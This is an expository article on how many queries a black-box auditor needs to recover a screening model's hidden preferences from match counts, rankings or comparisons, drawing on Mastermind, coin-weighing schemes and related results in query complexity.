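# How many queries an auditor who sees only rankings needs to identify a hidden bit string in a model

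## The auditing problem and what a query lower bound means

In a black-box audit, the auditor can send inputs to a model and read its answers but cannot see its code, internal numbers or training data. What the auditor can learn depends on how many inputs they can send and how much each answer reveals. Query complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, makes this dependence precise by studying the fewest questions needed to identify an unknown object when every answer follows a fixed rule. The board game Mastermind is one such problem. As Benjamin Doerr explains in *Query Complexity*, one player hides a code of four pegs, each in one of six colours, and the other guesses codes and learns after each guess how many positions match, but not which ones.

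Hiring software is a practical case of the auditing problem. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in their names, and asked for a one-word yes or no on whether each applicant should get a phone screen. There is legal pressure to run such tests. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

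### A screening model with n hidden preferences

In a simplified hiring case, a screening model reads applications made of n yes/no attributes, such as whether the applicant holds a licence or has had a career break. For each attribute, the model prefers one of the two values. These preferences form the hidden n-bit string z, with a 1 where the model prefers yes and a 0 where it prefers no. The auditor wants to recover z and submits made-up applications, each also a string of n bits. In the simplest version, the model scores an application by the number of attributes on which it matches z. With n = 5 and z = 10110, the application 11100 matches in the first, third and fifth places and scores 3.

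An oracle is an idealised model that answers each query by a fixed, known rule. A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer it returns. Suppose the auditor sends 11100, then 10100, then 00010, which score 3, 4 and 3. Under count feedback, the auditor sees those scores. Under ranking feedback, the auditor sees only the order of all inputs queried so far, including ties, so 10100 ranks first and the other two tie below it. Under comparison feedback, each query shows only how the new input compares with one earlier input that the auditor chooses. The third query would therefore show either that 00010 ties with 11100 or that it scores lower than 10100.

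Doerr and Winzen (2011), in *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, formally defined ranking feedback. The rank of an input is one plus the number of inputs queried so far with a lower score, so equal scores share a rank. They also showed that the auditor would learn exactly as much if the oracle replaced the ranks with invented numbers that kept the same order.

That equivalence matters for real scores because their scale is often unknown. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models judge 210 made-up résumés for 14 jobs, and looked for the cutoff on each model's 0–100 scale that best reproduced the same model's shortlisting decisions. The cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 70 goes with a shortlisting on one model and a rejection on another. To an auditor who does not know the scale, such a score is closer to a rank than to a count. Auditors often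 see no score at all. In hiring, credit scoring and college admissions, auditors of rankings typically observe only the input features and the output ranking, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

### Strategies and their cost

An auditor's strategy is fixed in advance if the auditor writes all the applications before sending any, and adaptive if the auditor chooses each application in light of earlier answers. Fixed strategies are a special case of adaptive ones, since an auditor can ignore the answers until the end. Carola Doerr (2018) writes in the survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* that, for most problems, the number of queries needed differs by large factors between the two kinds.

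A strategy's worst-case query count is the number of queries it needs for the z that requires the most. If the auditor chooses applications at random, the number can vary between runs even for the same z, so theorists average over the random choices and then take the z with the highest average. Carola Doerr's survey uses this measure throughout, but it counts queries until the strategy first submits z itself. An auditor who has worked out z can submit it with one more query, so subtracting one from a lower bound in the survey gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to identify z.

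An upper bound is a number of queries with which some known strategy succeeds. In one simple strategy, the auditor sends any application, then n more, each differing from the first in a single attribute. For each attribute, the preferred value is the one in the higher-scoring application. For n = 1,024 this takes 1,025 queries, and it works equally well with counts, rankings or comparisons. It amounts to repeating the paired-résumé method of Gao and colleagues for every attribute.

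A lower bound is a number of queries below which no strategy can succeed under the stated rule. It is harder to prove than an upper bound because it must cover every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of. For randomized strategies, the usual tool is Yao's minimax principle. If the hidden string z is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the lowest average number of queries that any deterministic strategy can achieve is a lower bound on the expected number that any randomized strategy needs for its worst z.

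### Counting the possible answers

The most general lower bound needs almost no mathematics. Suppose each answer takes at most A different values. After one query there are at most A possible records of what happened, after two at most A × A, and after q queries at most A^q. If two different hidden strings would produce the same record, the auditor cannot tell them apart; an adaptive auditor is no better off, because identical answers lead to identical next questions. There are 2^n possible hidden strings, and each needs a record of its own. So A^q must be at least 2^n, which rearranges to

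q ≥ n / log₂ A.

The logarithm can be read as a measure of information. An auditor learns one bit from a yes/no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. An answer with four equally likely values is worth two such answers, or two bits, and one with eight is worth three. In general, an answer with A possible values carries at most log₂ A bits. The hidden string holds n bits, so the auditor needs at least n/log₂ A queries. Doerr's survey gives the version for the worst-case average number of queries, which is lower by about one query because a strategy can finish early by luck.

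Roy and colleagues tried six answer formats on their résumés, and five of them give values of A directly. The table also includes the match count from the screening example.

| Answer format | Values (A) | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed for n = 1,024, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | 2 | 1.00 | 1,024 |
| Stronger of two applications, or tie | 3 | 1.58 | 647 |
| Suitability category, 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 442 |
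| Order of four applications | 24 | 4.58 | 224 |
| Whole-number score, 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 154 |
| Number of matches, 0 to 1,024 | 1,025 | 10.00 | 103 |

The order of four requires up to four applications per answer, so its 224 is less of an advantage than it appears. Under ranking feedback, A is not constant, because a longer list has more places to insert a new item. The argument still works if we multiply the numbers of available places instead of raising a single A to a power.

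These are lower bounds, and there may be no strategy that reaches them. The argument treats all A values as equally likely, but the match count of a randomly written application is near n/2 far more often than near 0 or n. A stronger example is the sixth format that Roy and colleagues tested, a rubric that labels the evidence for each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Six qualifications give 729 possible answers, but the labels describe the application, so a model could fill them in perfectly without revealing anything about which qualifications it prefers.

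No number of queries is enough if the hidden string never changes an answer the auditor sees. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a backend engineering job, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they added three preferred qualifications to the original, it rose to 81.2. The model still shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who saw only its shortlisting decisions on these résumés would have got the same record whatever the model preferred. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), a theoretical study of auditing, defines a property as testable if any two models that agree on every input also agree on the property, so a hidden string that never changes an answer is not testable.

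The lower bounds also apply only to an auditor who wants all of z. Finding the preferred value of a single attribute takes two queries under count feedback, however large n is. Most fairness auditors want even less, just an average. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) counts the queries needed for an estimate's mean error over 20 runs to fall below a chosen threshold. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate of the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. These small query counts don't contradict the table, because the auditors weren't trying to recover a string.

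### Carrying a bound from one oracle to another

Suppose a strategy recovers z from rankings in q queries. An auditor who receives counts can run the same strategy by sorting the applications by count and using only the order, so that auditor also finishes in q queries. Therefore q cannot be smaller than the lower bound for counts, and the lower bound of 103 for n = 1,024 also holds for rankings. It holds for comparisons for the same reason. In general, if a weaker answer can be computed from a richer one, every lower bound for the richer oracle also holds for the weaker one. Carola Doerr states this as a theorem in her survey, along with a companion theorem that restricting the auditor's strategies can never reduce the number of queries needed.

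An upper bound for a richer oracle does not carry over to a weaker one. If an oracle marks which attributes of an application match z, one query reveals the whole string. The match count is just the sum of those marks, yet an auditor who gets only the count needs at least 103 queries. A good strategy for the richer oracle may rely entirely on information that the weaker oracle leaves out. Whether an upper bound carries over therefore has to be settled case by case, and Doerr and Winzen needed a new algorithm to show that an auditor can identify the string from rankings of match counts in the same number of queries as from the counts themselves, up to a constant factor.

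The rule does not hold in reverse. The 1,024 answers in the first row of the table are a lower bound for an auditor who sees only shortlisting decisions, but not necessarily for one who sees scores.

The rule also fails when the real model reveals information that the oracle does not, most obviously through explanations. Yadav and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and asked how many queries it takes to find out whether a given feature affects the decision. If the model's owner returns a counterfactual explanation, meaning the closest input that would have received the opposite decision, a single query is enough. The change from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to the list of weights, so a feature with zero weight stays the same. The change also reveals the sign of every weight, which is what z records in the screening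 example, though the theorem concerns numerical features that can change by any amount. Without explanations, learning a linear classifier with d features takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the tolerated error. Some explanations are less helpful. An anchor, which is a region around the input where the decision stays the same, can in the worst case add no information beyond the decision itself.

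Response time can also leak information. Some services store the processed beginnings of recent prompts, so they respond faster when a new prompt starts the same way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed 17 providers and detected this caching in 8 of them. Reusing a shared beginning when the endings differ is possible only in decoder-only Transformers, so the timings were evidence that an OpenAI embedding model had that architecture, which was not publicly known. The counting argument still holds when there are such leaks, but A must then count every outcome the auditor can distinguish, including differences in delay.

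### What the idealised results assume

The exact results for these oracles rest on five assumptions. The auditor can set each bit of an application independently. Answers are exact, so the same application always gets the same answer. The model does not change between queries. The auditor knows everything about the score except the hidden string z, for instance that it counts matches with equal weight. Finally, the auditor gets partial credit, meaning that an input closer to z gets a visibly different answer. A trigger, which is a specific input pattern that alone sets off a hidden behaviour, gives no partial credit.

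Real screening models do not fit most of these assumptions well. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which governs random variation in a model's output, to zero and treated each decision as deterministic. Roy and colleagues used the same setting but called each model 20 times per résumé to allow for variation between calls. They also found that the order of presentation matters, since two of their four models picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Equal weights look doubtful, because the estimated effects on the score differed between required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. Preferences can also change between releases. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names in GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black-coded names in the later GPT-4o-mini. Partial credit was also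 scarce. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8% of 24,024 pairs, so two queries would usually not settle an attribute.

An owner may also alter the answers to hide disparities between groups, a case that Ajarra and Basu (2026) analyse in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*.

Most of these failures affect the upper bounds but not the lower bounds. An auditor who cannot set some of the bits, or who gets answers with random error added, is worse off than the idealised auditor, so the idealised lower bound still applies. However, the lower bound of 103 queries no longer holds if the score has unequal weights, because an exact score can then take far more than 1,025 values.

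Treating an audit as a game of Mastermind is an analogy, not an established auditing standard. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known difficulties. Related fields have also used the analogy. *Nonadaptive Mastermind Algorithms for String and Vector Databases, with Case Studies* (2010) applied the match count to queries against private databases, and Benjamin Doerr gives the example of comparing two genomes while disclosing only a vague measure of their similarity. *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data* (2024) reduced the task of uncovering a watermark in synthetic tables to two-colour Mastermind, and warned that the resulting bound assumes a numerical score with every query.

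Query counts are relevant to the policy debate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to get, at a minimum, black-box access "with permissive rate limits". How permissive the limits must be depends on what the auditor wants to find out and what each answer contains.

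## A model that reports how many bits match

If the screening model answers each application with the exact number of attributes on which it matches z, the auditor's problem is one that mathematicians largely solved in the 1960s as a puzzle about coins. In the puzzle, counterfeit coins weigh 9 grams, genuine ones weigh 10, and an accurate scale shows the total weight of any group of coins. H. S. Shapiro asked in 1960 how few weighings would find the counterfeits among five coins, and N. J. Fine asked the same for n coins. Erdős and Rényi studied the coin puzzle in *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (1963), together with the problem of finding a bit string from match counts, which is the same as Mastermind with two colours.

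### Turning weighings into match counts

Write a 1 in the hidden string for each counterfeit coin, and a 1 in the query for each coin on the scale. A weighing then shows t, the number of positions where both strings have a 1. A match count is larger, because it also includes the positions where both have a 0. If the hidden string has w ones and the query has v ones, then

matches = n − w − v + 2t.

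For z = 10110 and the application 11100, w and v are both 3 and the strings share two ones, so the score is 5 − 3 − 3 + 4 = 3.

The auditor wrote the query and so knows v. An auditor who also knows w can compute t from the match count, or the match count from t. One query finds w, since an application with "yes" for every attribute scores the number of ones in z. With one extra query, the auditor can therefore convert any weighing scheme into a scheme for match counts, or the reverse.

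### Four coins in three weighings

Weighing n coins one at a time takes n weighings, and no method does better for up to three coins. For four coins, Erdős and Rényi use three weighings: coins 1, 2 and 3, then coins 1, 3 and 4, then coins 1, 2 and 4. They list the results for all 16 possible sets of counterfeits, and no two sets give the same three numbers.

Coin 1 is on the scale three times and every other coin twice. Coins 2, 3 and 4 therefore add an even number to the sum of the three counterfeit counts, so the sum is odd exactly when coin 1 is counterfeit. If the counts are 2, 1 and 2, the sum is 5 and coin 1 is counterfeit. Subtracting it from each count leaves 1, 0 and 1. The 0 means coins 3 and 4 are genuine, so coin 2 is the other counterfeit.

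Match counts first save a query at five attributes, which take four queries, the same number as four attributes. The applications 11111, 11100, 01010 and 01101 identify any five-bit string, and the auditor can write all four before seeing any scores. For z = 10110 they score 3, 3, 2 and 1, and no other string produces that sequence.

### Why a count is worth about half its face value

A count has at most n + 1 values, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of n/log₂(n + 1) queries for both coins and matches, which is the 103 given earlier for n = 1,024. The argument treats every answer as providing a full ten bits of information, but the answer to an application written in advance cannot provide that much.

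To see why, suppose each bit of z is set by a fair coin toss. Whatever the application contains, each attribute then matches with probability one half, independently of the rest, so the score behaves like the number of heads in 1,024 tosses. It averages 512 with a standard deviation of 16, and about 96% of the time it falls between 480 and 544. In general, the score usually falls within a few multiples of √n of n/2. Specifying one of roughly √n values takes log₂ √n bits, which is half of log₂ n.

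The entropy of this score, meaning the average information in one answer when its possible values are not equally likely, is 6.05 bits. Several answers together carry at most the sum of what each carries alone, and they must determine 1,024 random bits. An auditor who writes every application in advance therefore needs at least 1,024/6.05 queries, which rounds up to 170. Lindström gave this version of the argument in *On a Combinatory Detection Problem I* in 1964. Erdős and Rényi had already shown, with a different counting argument, that fixed strategies need about 2n/log₂ n queries when n is large, twice the general bound.

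For match counts, these lower bounds can be raised by considering whether scores are odd or even. Changing one attribute of an application always moves its score up or down by exactly one, so after the first score the auditor can predict whether any later score will be odd or even. This rules out about half of the 1,025 possible values, and each later answer therefore gives about one bit less information. For n = 1,024, the lower bound rises from 103 to 114 queries for any strategy, and from 170 to 203 for fixed strategies.

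The entropy argument does not extend to adaptive strategies. An adaptive auditor's next application depends on earlier scores, and therefore on z. The matches between that application and z need not behave like independent coin tosses, and its score might be spread over many more values.

### Writing the applications at random

Erdős and Rényi obtained their upper bound by choosing queries by coin toss and calculating the probability that those queries would fail to identify the string.

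If two candidate strings differ in d positions, an application matches exactly one of them at each of those positions. The candidates get the same score only if the application matches each of them at d/2 of those positions, which is impossible when d is odd. When d is even, a random application does this with probability about √(2/(πd)). Most pairs of strings differ in around half their positions, so the chance of a tie is on the order of 1/√n, and the chance that the two candidates tie on all of s random applications is roughly n^(−s/2).

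A list of s random applications is likely to eliminate all 2^n − 1 incorrect strings once n^(s/2) exceeds 2^n, which happens at about 2n/log₂ n queries. A single list that works for every possible z takes more queries, because it has to separate every pair of strings. Whether two strings tie depends only on their difference, which at each position is −1, 0 or 1. There are therefore 3^n patterns to rule out instead of 2^n, and the number of queries grows to n log₂ 9/log₂ n, or about 3.17n/log₂ n.

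These formulas apply to large n, but the sums behind them can be computed for n = 1,024. With 220 random applications, the chance that any string other than a given z still fits the model's reports is below one in a million. A single random list that can identify every possible z needs about 325 applications.

An auditor with 220 random scores would have enough information to identify z but might still be unable to work it out. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2022) cites a proof that even deciding whether some two-colour code fits a given list of guesses and scores is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. The query count does not measure this computing time.

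### Schemes that reach the constant 2

Lindström found a scheme that does not rely on chance and is easy to decode. For any k of at least 2, it classifies k·2^(k−1) coins in 2^k − 1 weighings. For example, it classifies four coins in three weighings when k = 2, and 1,024 coins in 255 weighings when k = 8.

The scheme for 1,024 coins extends the odd-or-even trick from the four-coin example. Seven special coins are on the scale in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of the weighings, respectively, and each remaining coin is on it in exactly 128. If we add up the counts from all 255 weighings and divide by 128, the remainder comes only from the seven special coins, because the others contribute multiples of 128. The binary digits of the remainder show which of the seven are counterfeit.

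Lindström then repeats the step on smaller groups of weighings. He labels the weighings with the 255 non-empty subsets of an eight-element set. For each seven-element subset, the auditor adds the counts of the 127 weighings whose labels lie inside it, subtracts the contribution of the coins already identified, and divides by 64. The remainder gives six more coins. Each six-element subset then gives five coins, each five-element subset gives four, and so on down to one coin for each pair. The auditor finds the last 255 coins by solving linear equations from the 255 counts.

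An auditor who sees match counts adds the all-yes application to find the number of ones, for a total of 256 queries. Lindström also built a scheme directly for match counts, which handles 1,025 bits in 256 queries. His follow-up paper, *On a Combinatorial Problem in Number Theory* (1965), introduced another way to construct such schemes that covers sizes between the powers of two. With this construction, m weighings are enough for as many coins as there are 1s in the numbers from 1 to m written in binary.

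Cantor and Mills reached the same constant independently, with a recursive construction that Martinsson and Su write out. Suppose m weighings are enough to identify the counterfeits in a group of coins. Take two groups of that size, U and V, and m extra coins. Each old weighing becomes two new ones. The first counts the counterfeits among the selected coins of U and V plus one of the extra coins, and the second subtracts V's count from U's. The two results add up to twice U's count plus the extra coin, so an odd sum means that the extra coin is counterfeit. This also gives the separate counts for U and V, from which the old scheme identifies the counterfeits in each group. Twice as many weighings therefore handle more than twice as many coins. A real scale cannot subtract, so each subtraction would seem to need two weighings, but Cantor and Mills avoided the extra weighings by a more careful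 analysis.

| Task under count feedback, n = 1,024 | Queries |
|---|---|
| Any strategy, counting argument | at least 103 |
| Any strategy, using odd and even scores | at least 114 |
| Fixed in advance, entropy of one score | at least 170 |
| Fixed in advance, using odd and even scores | at least 203 |
| Random applications, identifying a given z almost surely | 220 |
| Lindström's scheme, number of ones known | 255 |
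| Lindström's scheme, number of ones unknown | 256 |
| One random list that works for every z | about 325 |
| Changing one attribute at a time | 1,024 |

The formula 2n/log₂ n gives 205 here. It ignores terms that shrink only slowly as n grows, so 205 queries may not be enough.

The constant 2 also holds for at least one other scoring rule. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *The Exact Asymptotic Constant in the Metric Dimension of Jaccard Space*, studies the Jaccard distance, which search and matching software often uses. The Jaccard distance between two sets is the number of elements in exactly one of them, divided by the number in at least one. A query therefore gives a ratio instead of the count that the coin scale gives, and for three elements this reduces the number of queries needed from three to two. For large n the advantage disappears, and fixed strategies again need about 2n/log₂ n queries.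 Among hidden sets of equal size, the distance to a given query carries exactly the same information as a weighing.

### Whether adaptivity saves the factor of two

This was still open when Martinsson (2023) reviewed the problem in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*. The best general lower bound was n/log₂(n + 1), and the best upper bound came from the fixed schemes of the 1960s. Martinsson considers it reasonable to think that good adaptive strategies would get more information from each answer, but how much more is unknown. For the screening model with 1,024 attributes, the best adaptive strategy could need as few as 114 queries or as many as 256.

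This uncertainty matters fairly little to an auditor, because sending all the applications in one batch takes at most about twice as many as the best adaptive strategy, and a batch is easier to run and document.

For larger alphabets, Chvátal showed in 1983 that random fixed guesses stay within a constant factor of the counting bound as long as the number of symbols, or colours, is well below n. But with n colours, a fixed strategy needs on the order of n log n guesses, while Martinsson's adaptive strategy needs only on the order of n.

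### When the auditor already knows most of the string

All of these lower bounds assume that any of the 2^n strings could be the hidden one, but an auditor can often rule many of them out. Suppose last year's audit recovered all 1,024 preferences of the screening model, and the auditor knows that the new release changed exactly ten of them but not which ten. There are about 2^78 ways to choose the ten, so the auditor is missing about 78 bits rather than 1,024.

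The auditor now uses last year's string as a default. An application that copies it scores 1,024 minus the number of changed preferences. If the auditor flips the default on a group of attributes, they can calculate from the new score how many of the changes lie in that group, using the same formula that turned match counts into weighings. The changed preferences correspond to the counterfeit coins.

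The auditor can find the changes by repeated halving. The auditor tests one half of the attributes, gets the count for the other half by subtraction, and then splits every part that still contains a change. There are ten rounds of splitting, with at most ten parts to split in each, so the search takes at most 76 queries, including the first. With ten changes, each answer has at most 11 possible values, so by the counting argument any strategy needs at least 23 queries.

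The same point holds for any list of candidates that includes the true string, whether or not the candidates resemble a default. A random application gives two different strings different scores at least half the time, however long the strings are. Each query therefore eliminates, on average, at least half of the remaining wrong candidates. If a million candidates remain, 27 random applications have a more than 99% chance of leaving only the true one, whether n is 1,024 or 1,000,000. The number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

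For long strings with many changes, halving wastes information because it tests the parts one by one. *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* (Bshouty, 2009) removes most of this waste. If d coins out of n are counterfeit, halving takes about d log₂(n/d) weighings. Bshouty's adaptive algorithm starts the same way, but once more than √d parts still contain counterfeits, it weighs selected halves together. A scheme related to Lindström's then recovers the separate count for each part. This reduces the total to about 2d log₂(n/d)/log₂ d weighings, and the computation stays fast.

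Bshouty calls this optimal, which in that paper generally means within a factor of two of the lower bound. The lower bound is d log₂(n/d)/log₂ d for adaptive strategies and twice that for fixed ones, so the question of whether adaptive strategies need fewer queries also arises in the sparse case. *Quantitative group testing* is another name for the same task, with infected samples in place of counterfeit coins. *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* (2026) gives the same order of growth as both necessary and sufficient for fixed tests when d grows like n^θ for a fixed θ between 0 and 1.

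### Reading DNA from match scores

Goodrich (2009), in *Learning Character Strings via Mastermind Queries, with a Case Study Involving mtDNA*, tested the value of a good default on real data. To protect privacy, cryptographic protocols let two parties compare DNA sequences so that each learns only a similarity score. Goodrich asked how many comparisons it would take to recover the whole sequence from the scores.

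The data were 1,000 human mitochondrial DNA sequences from the public database GenBank. On average, a person's sequence differed from the standard 16,568-letter reference sequence by 28 substituted letters and about one deletion and one insertion. Goodrich simulated an attacker who knows the reference sequence and the sites where people's sequences vary.

For the 453 sequences that differed only by substitutions, the attacker used plain match counts. The first query is the reference, and its score shows how many letters differ. DNA has four letters, so the attacker sends three more queries, each replacing the reference letter at every variable site with a different alternative. Their scores show how many sites carry each alternative. The attacker then repeatedly halves the list of sites, dropping any part with no substitutions left to find. With s substitutions and M variable sites, the search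 takes at most s⌈log₂ M⌉ + 4 queries.

The simulated attacks took 219.6 queries on average, and 90% of them finished within 375. An attacker who knew nothing about human DNA would have to consider all 4^16,568 sequences. A match count has 16,569 possible values, so by the counting argument this attacker would need at least 2,365 queries. The simulated attacks needed only about a tenth as many because almost none of those sequences belong to a real person.

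Insertions and deletions shift every letter after them, which makes a position-by-position count of matches unreliable. Goodrich therefore used an alignment score for all 1,000 sequences. The score is the length of the longest series of letters that appears in both sequences in the same order, gaps allowed. These attacks averaged 536.3 queries, and 90% finished within 875.

The number of queries in the match-count attacks varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 139.1, because it is nearly proportional to the number of differences from the reference. Goodrich links those differences to the history of human migration, so attacks on some populations take fewer queries than attacks on others. Similarly, an auditor who starts from an old release of a model would need more queries the more the model has changed.

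The simulation made the attack easier by supplying the list of variable sites. The search would miss a substitution at an unlisted site, but the attacker could tell that something was missing, because the first query's score fixes the total number of differences and the ones found later would not add up to it.

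## A model that only ranks its inputs

Suppose the auditor sees only how the applications rank by number of matches, including ties. Doerr and Winzen proved that the auditor can still recover z in order n/log n queries, meaning at most a fixed multiple of n/log n once n is large. Seeing the exact counts would not improve on that order. The result depends on all attributes having equal weight. When each attribute outweighs all the lesser ones combined, Doerr and Winzen found that an auditor who sees only rankings needs order n queries.

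### What one rank is worth

A single query can give the auditor several bits, because a ranking compares each new application with every earlier one. One comparison has only three outcomes (higher, lower or equal), so it gives little more than one bit. But if the auditor has already sent 100 applications with different scores, the new one can tie with any of them, fall between two neighbours, or land at either end. That makes 201 possible places, worth up to 7.65 bits. In general, m earlier inputs leave at most 2m + 1 places, as Doerr and Lengler (2015) point out in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*.

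Multiplying the number of places available to each successive query, 1 × 3 × 5 and so on, gives a lower bound of 151 queries for n = 1,024. Accounting for ties improves this bound, because every tie leaves fewer places for later inputs. The ranking after q queries contains all the earlier rankings, so the auditor can distinguish at most as many hidden strings as there are ways to order q items with ties allowed. Two items have 3 such orderings, three have 13 and four have 75. These are the ordered Bell numbers, which grow like q!/(2(ln 2)^(q+1)).

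There are about 2^1,021.9 orderings of 159 items, too few to distinguish 2^1,024 strings, and about 2^1,029.8 orderings of 160 items. Any ranking strategy for 1,024 attributes therefore needs at least 160 queries, compared with at least 114 under count feedback. An auditor who writes every application in advance needs at least 203 queries, because the lower bound for that case under count feedback also holds for rankings.

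Carola Doerr explains the growth for large n in the same way. There are t! ways to put t inputs in strict order, and log₂(t!) grows like t log t. Ties add only about half a bit per input. Collecting n bits from a ranking therefore takes at least about n/log₂ n queries.

### Turning ranks back into counts

Doerr and Winzen showed that an auditor can reach this order of growth by working out the hidden scores. Their strategy begins with 9n/ln n applications, with each attribute set by coin toss. Most match z on close to half of the attributes. When n is large enough, every match count from n/2 − 2√n to n/2 + 2√n almost certainly occurs. Applications with equal counts form tie groups in the ranking, and within this range neighbouring groups differ by exactly one match. The auditor can see the groups but does not yet know the count for each one.

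To find the tie group with n/2 matches, the auditor takes an application from the middle of the ranking and sends its complement, in which every answer is reversed. Each attribute matches z in exactly one of the two applications, so their match counts add up to n, and n/2 is halfway between them. If the two tie, both have n/2 matches. Otherwise, the auditor picks the middle tie group between them. With n = 1,024, for example, the two applications might have 509 and 515 matches. The auditor would see seven tie groups, counting their own, and the fourth would have 512 matches.

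The rest is counting. The next group up has 513 matches, the one above it 514, and so on in both directions until the edge of the range. (For odd n there is no count of exactly n/2, and a small variation of the same step finds the nearest whole number.)

The auditor now has exact counts for nearly all the random applications and can ignore the others. With high probability, only one string still fits, by the same argument that Erdős and Rényi used for counts. The auditor submits that string as the last query. The strategy takes 9n/ln n + 2 queries, and its chance of failure shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

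The strategy is barely adaptive. Apart from the final submission, only the complement depends on earlier answers, and the auditor could remove that dependence by adding the complement of the first application to the original batch.

Any strategy that uses only rankings also works when the auditor sees scores on an unknown scale. Doerr and Winzen leave open whether seeing such scores reduces the number of queries needed. If the scale is fixed, a randomized strategy might learn something about it and use this to choose better queries. A deterministic strategy needs as many queries in the worst case as it would with rankings alone, because an oracle could adjust the scale between answers without the auditor being able to tell.

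### Testing the result at 1,024 attributes

At n = 1,024, Doerr and Winzen's strategy takes 1,330 random applications by the formula 9n/ln n, while changing one attribute at a time takes 1,025. The formula exceeds n whenever ln n is below 9, so their strategy needs more applications than the simpler one until n passes about 8,100.

The guarantee behind it begins much later. Doerr and Winzen bound the probability that some count in the range is missing by

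6√n · exp(−9β√n / (8 ln n)), where β = e^(−16)/(2√π) ≈ 3.2 × 10^(−8).

Because β is so small, this expression stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until n reaches about 1.3 × 10^21, which is more attributes than any model has.

The bound is loose, but the condition does fail at n = 1,024. The range runs from 448 to 576 matches, and a random application has exactly 576 matches only about once in 120,000 tries, so a batch of 1,330 will almost always miss several counts near the ends. The audit would still work, because the proof uses a wider range than the auditor needs. In a typical batch of this size, the tie groups have no gaps from 512 out to nearly 40 matches on either side, and about 98% of the applications fall within that distance. The auditor could use those and discard the rest.

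The constant 9 is also larger than necessary. For instance, the proof assumes that only about half the applications fall in the range, although for random applications the share is over 99.9%. Doerr and Winzen wanted the right order of growth and say some of their estimates are not the best possible.

### A ladder of known scores

An auditor with 1,024 attributes can use well under 1,025 queries by first solving a small part of the string and then using it to measure scores. Doerr and Winzen similarly use a solved block of attributes to check guesses. Suppose the auditor knows k attributes and deliberately answers all of them wrongly. Reversing those answers raises the score by exactly k. If the auditor also reverses k other answers in the same query and the new application ties with the old one, those other answers must all have been right before the reversal.

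To take measurements, the auditor can start with 128 attributes and change them one at a time, keeping every change that moves the application up the ranking. After 129 queries, the auditor knows the preferred values of all 128. The auditor can then write applications that match z on exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 128 of these attributes, with the same answers to the other 896 each time. The scores of these applications form a scale with steps of one match. The first 129 queries have already produced about half of the scale, and the rest takes about 64 more.

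From then on, any application whose score lies within the ladder ties with exactly one rung. The tie gives the auditor the application's score, except for one unknown number, the count of the ladder's 896 shared answers that match z. The auditor can find this number by reversing all 896 answers, since the matches before and after add up to 896. This takes one query, or two if the reversed application's score falls outside the ladder.

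Finally, the auditor sends applications with random answers for the 896 unsolved attributes and with the 128 solved ones set so that the scores fall near the middle of the ladder. After 196 of these applications, the chance that any wrong string still fits is below one in a million. The total is about 390 queries, roughly two and a half times the lower bound of 160.

As with counts, working out z from random applications may take too much computation. Lindström's scheme for match counts is easy to decode and would bring the total to about 450. The auditor would first swap the meaning of yes and no for randomly chosen attributes, so that the scheme's scores also stay within the ladder.

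The number of rungs needed grows only slightly faster than √n, so it becomes negligible compared with n/log n as n grows. For large n, an auditor who uses random applications therefore needs about 2n/log₂ n queries with either rankings or counts. Doerr and Winzen's bound of 9n/ln n is about 13n/log₂ n. Doerr notes in a survey that the best constants for counts and rankings may differ, but the ladder removes the difference between the upper bounds.

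### One comparison per query

Under comparison feedback, the number of possible answers no longer grows as the audit goes on, so the cost rises to order n.

By the counting argument, the auditor needs at least n/log₂ 3 comparisons, or 647, if ties are shown, and at least 1,024 if they are not. The first application has nothing to be compared with, so the minimum number of queries is one higher in each case.

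Changing one attribute at a time takes exactly 1,024 comparisons and never produces a tie. If each comparison has only two possible answers, no strategy can use fewer comparisons in the worst case.

If the interface shows ties, the auditor can save comparisons by starting with a random application and changing two answers at once. With probability 1/4 both answers were wrong and the score rises by two, and with probability 1/4 both were right and it falls by two. In either case, one comparison settles both attributes. With probability 1/2 one answer was right and the other wrong, so the applications tie, and the auditor has to change one of the two separately to find out which. A pair therefore takes 1.5 comparisons on average, or 768 for 1,024 attributes, with a standard deviation of about 11. Because the starting application is random, this average holds for every z. In the worst case,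 every pair ties and the strategy takes 1,024 comparisons.

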